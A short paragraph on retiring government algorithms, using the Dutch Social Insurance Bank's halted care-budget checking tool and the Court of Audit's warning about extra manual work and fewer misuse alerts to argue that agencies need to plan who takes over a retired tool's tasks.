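Switching off a tool can also do harm. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to check applications for personal care budgets, and the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that the bank's staff would have more manual work and get fewer alerts about possible misuse. An agency planning to retire a tool needs to know which of the tool's tasks must still be done and who will do them from the day it is switched off.
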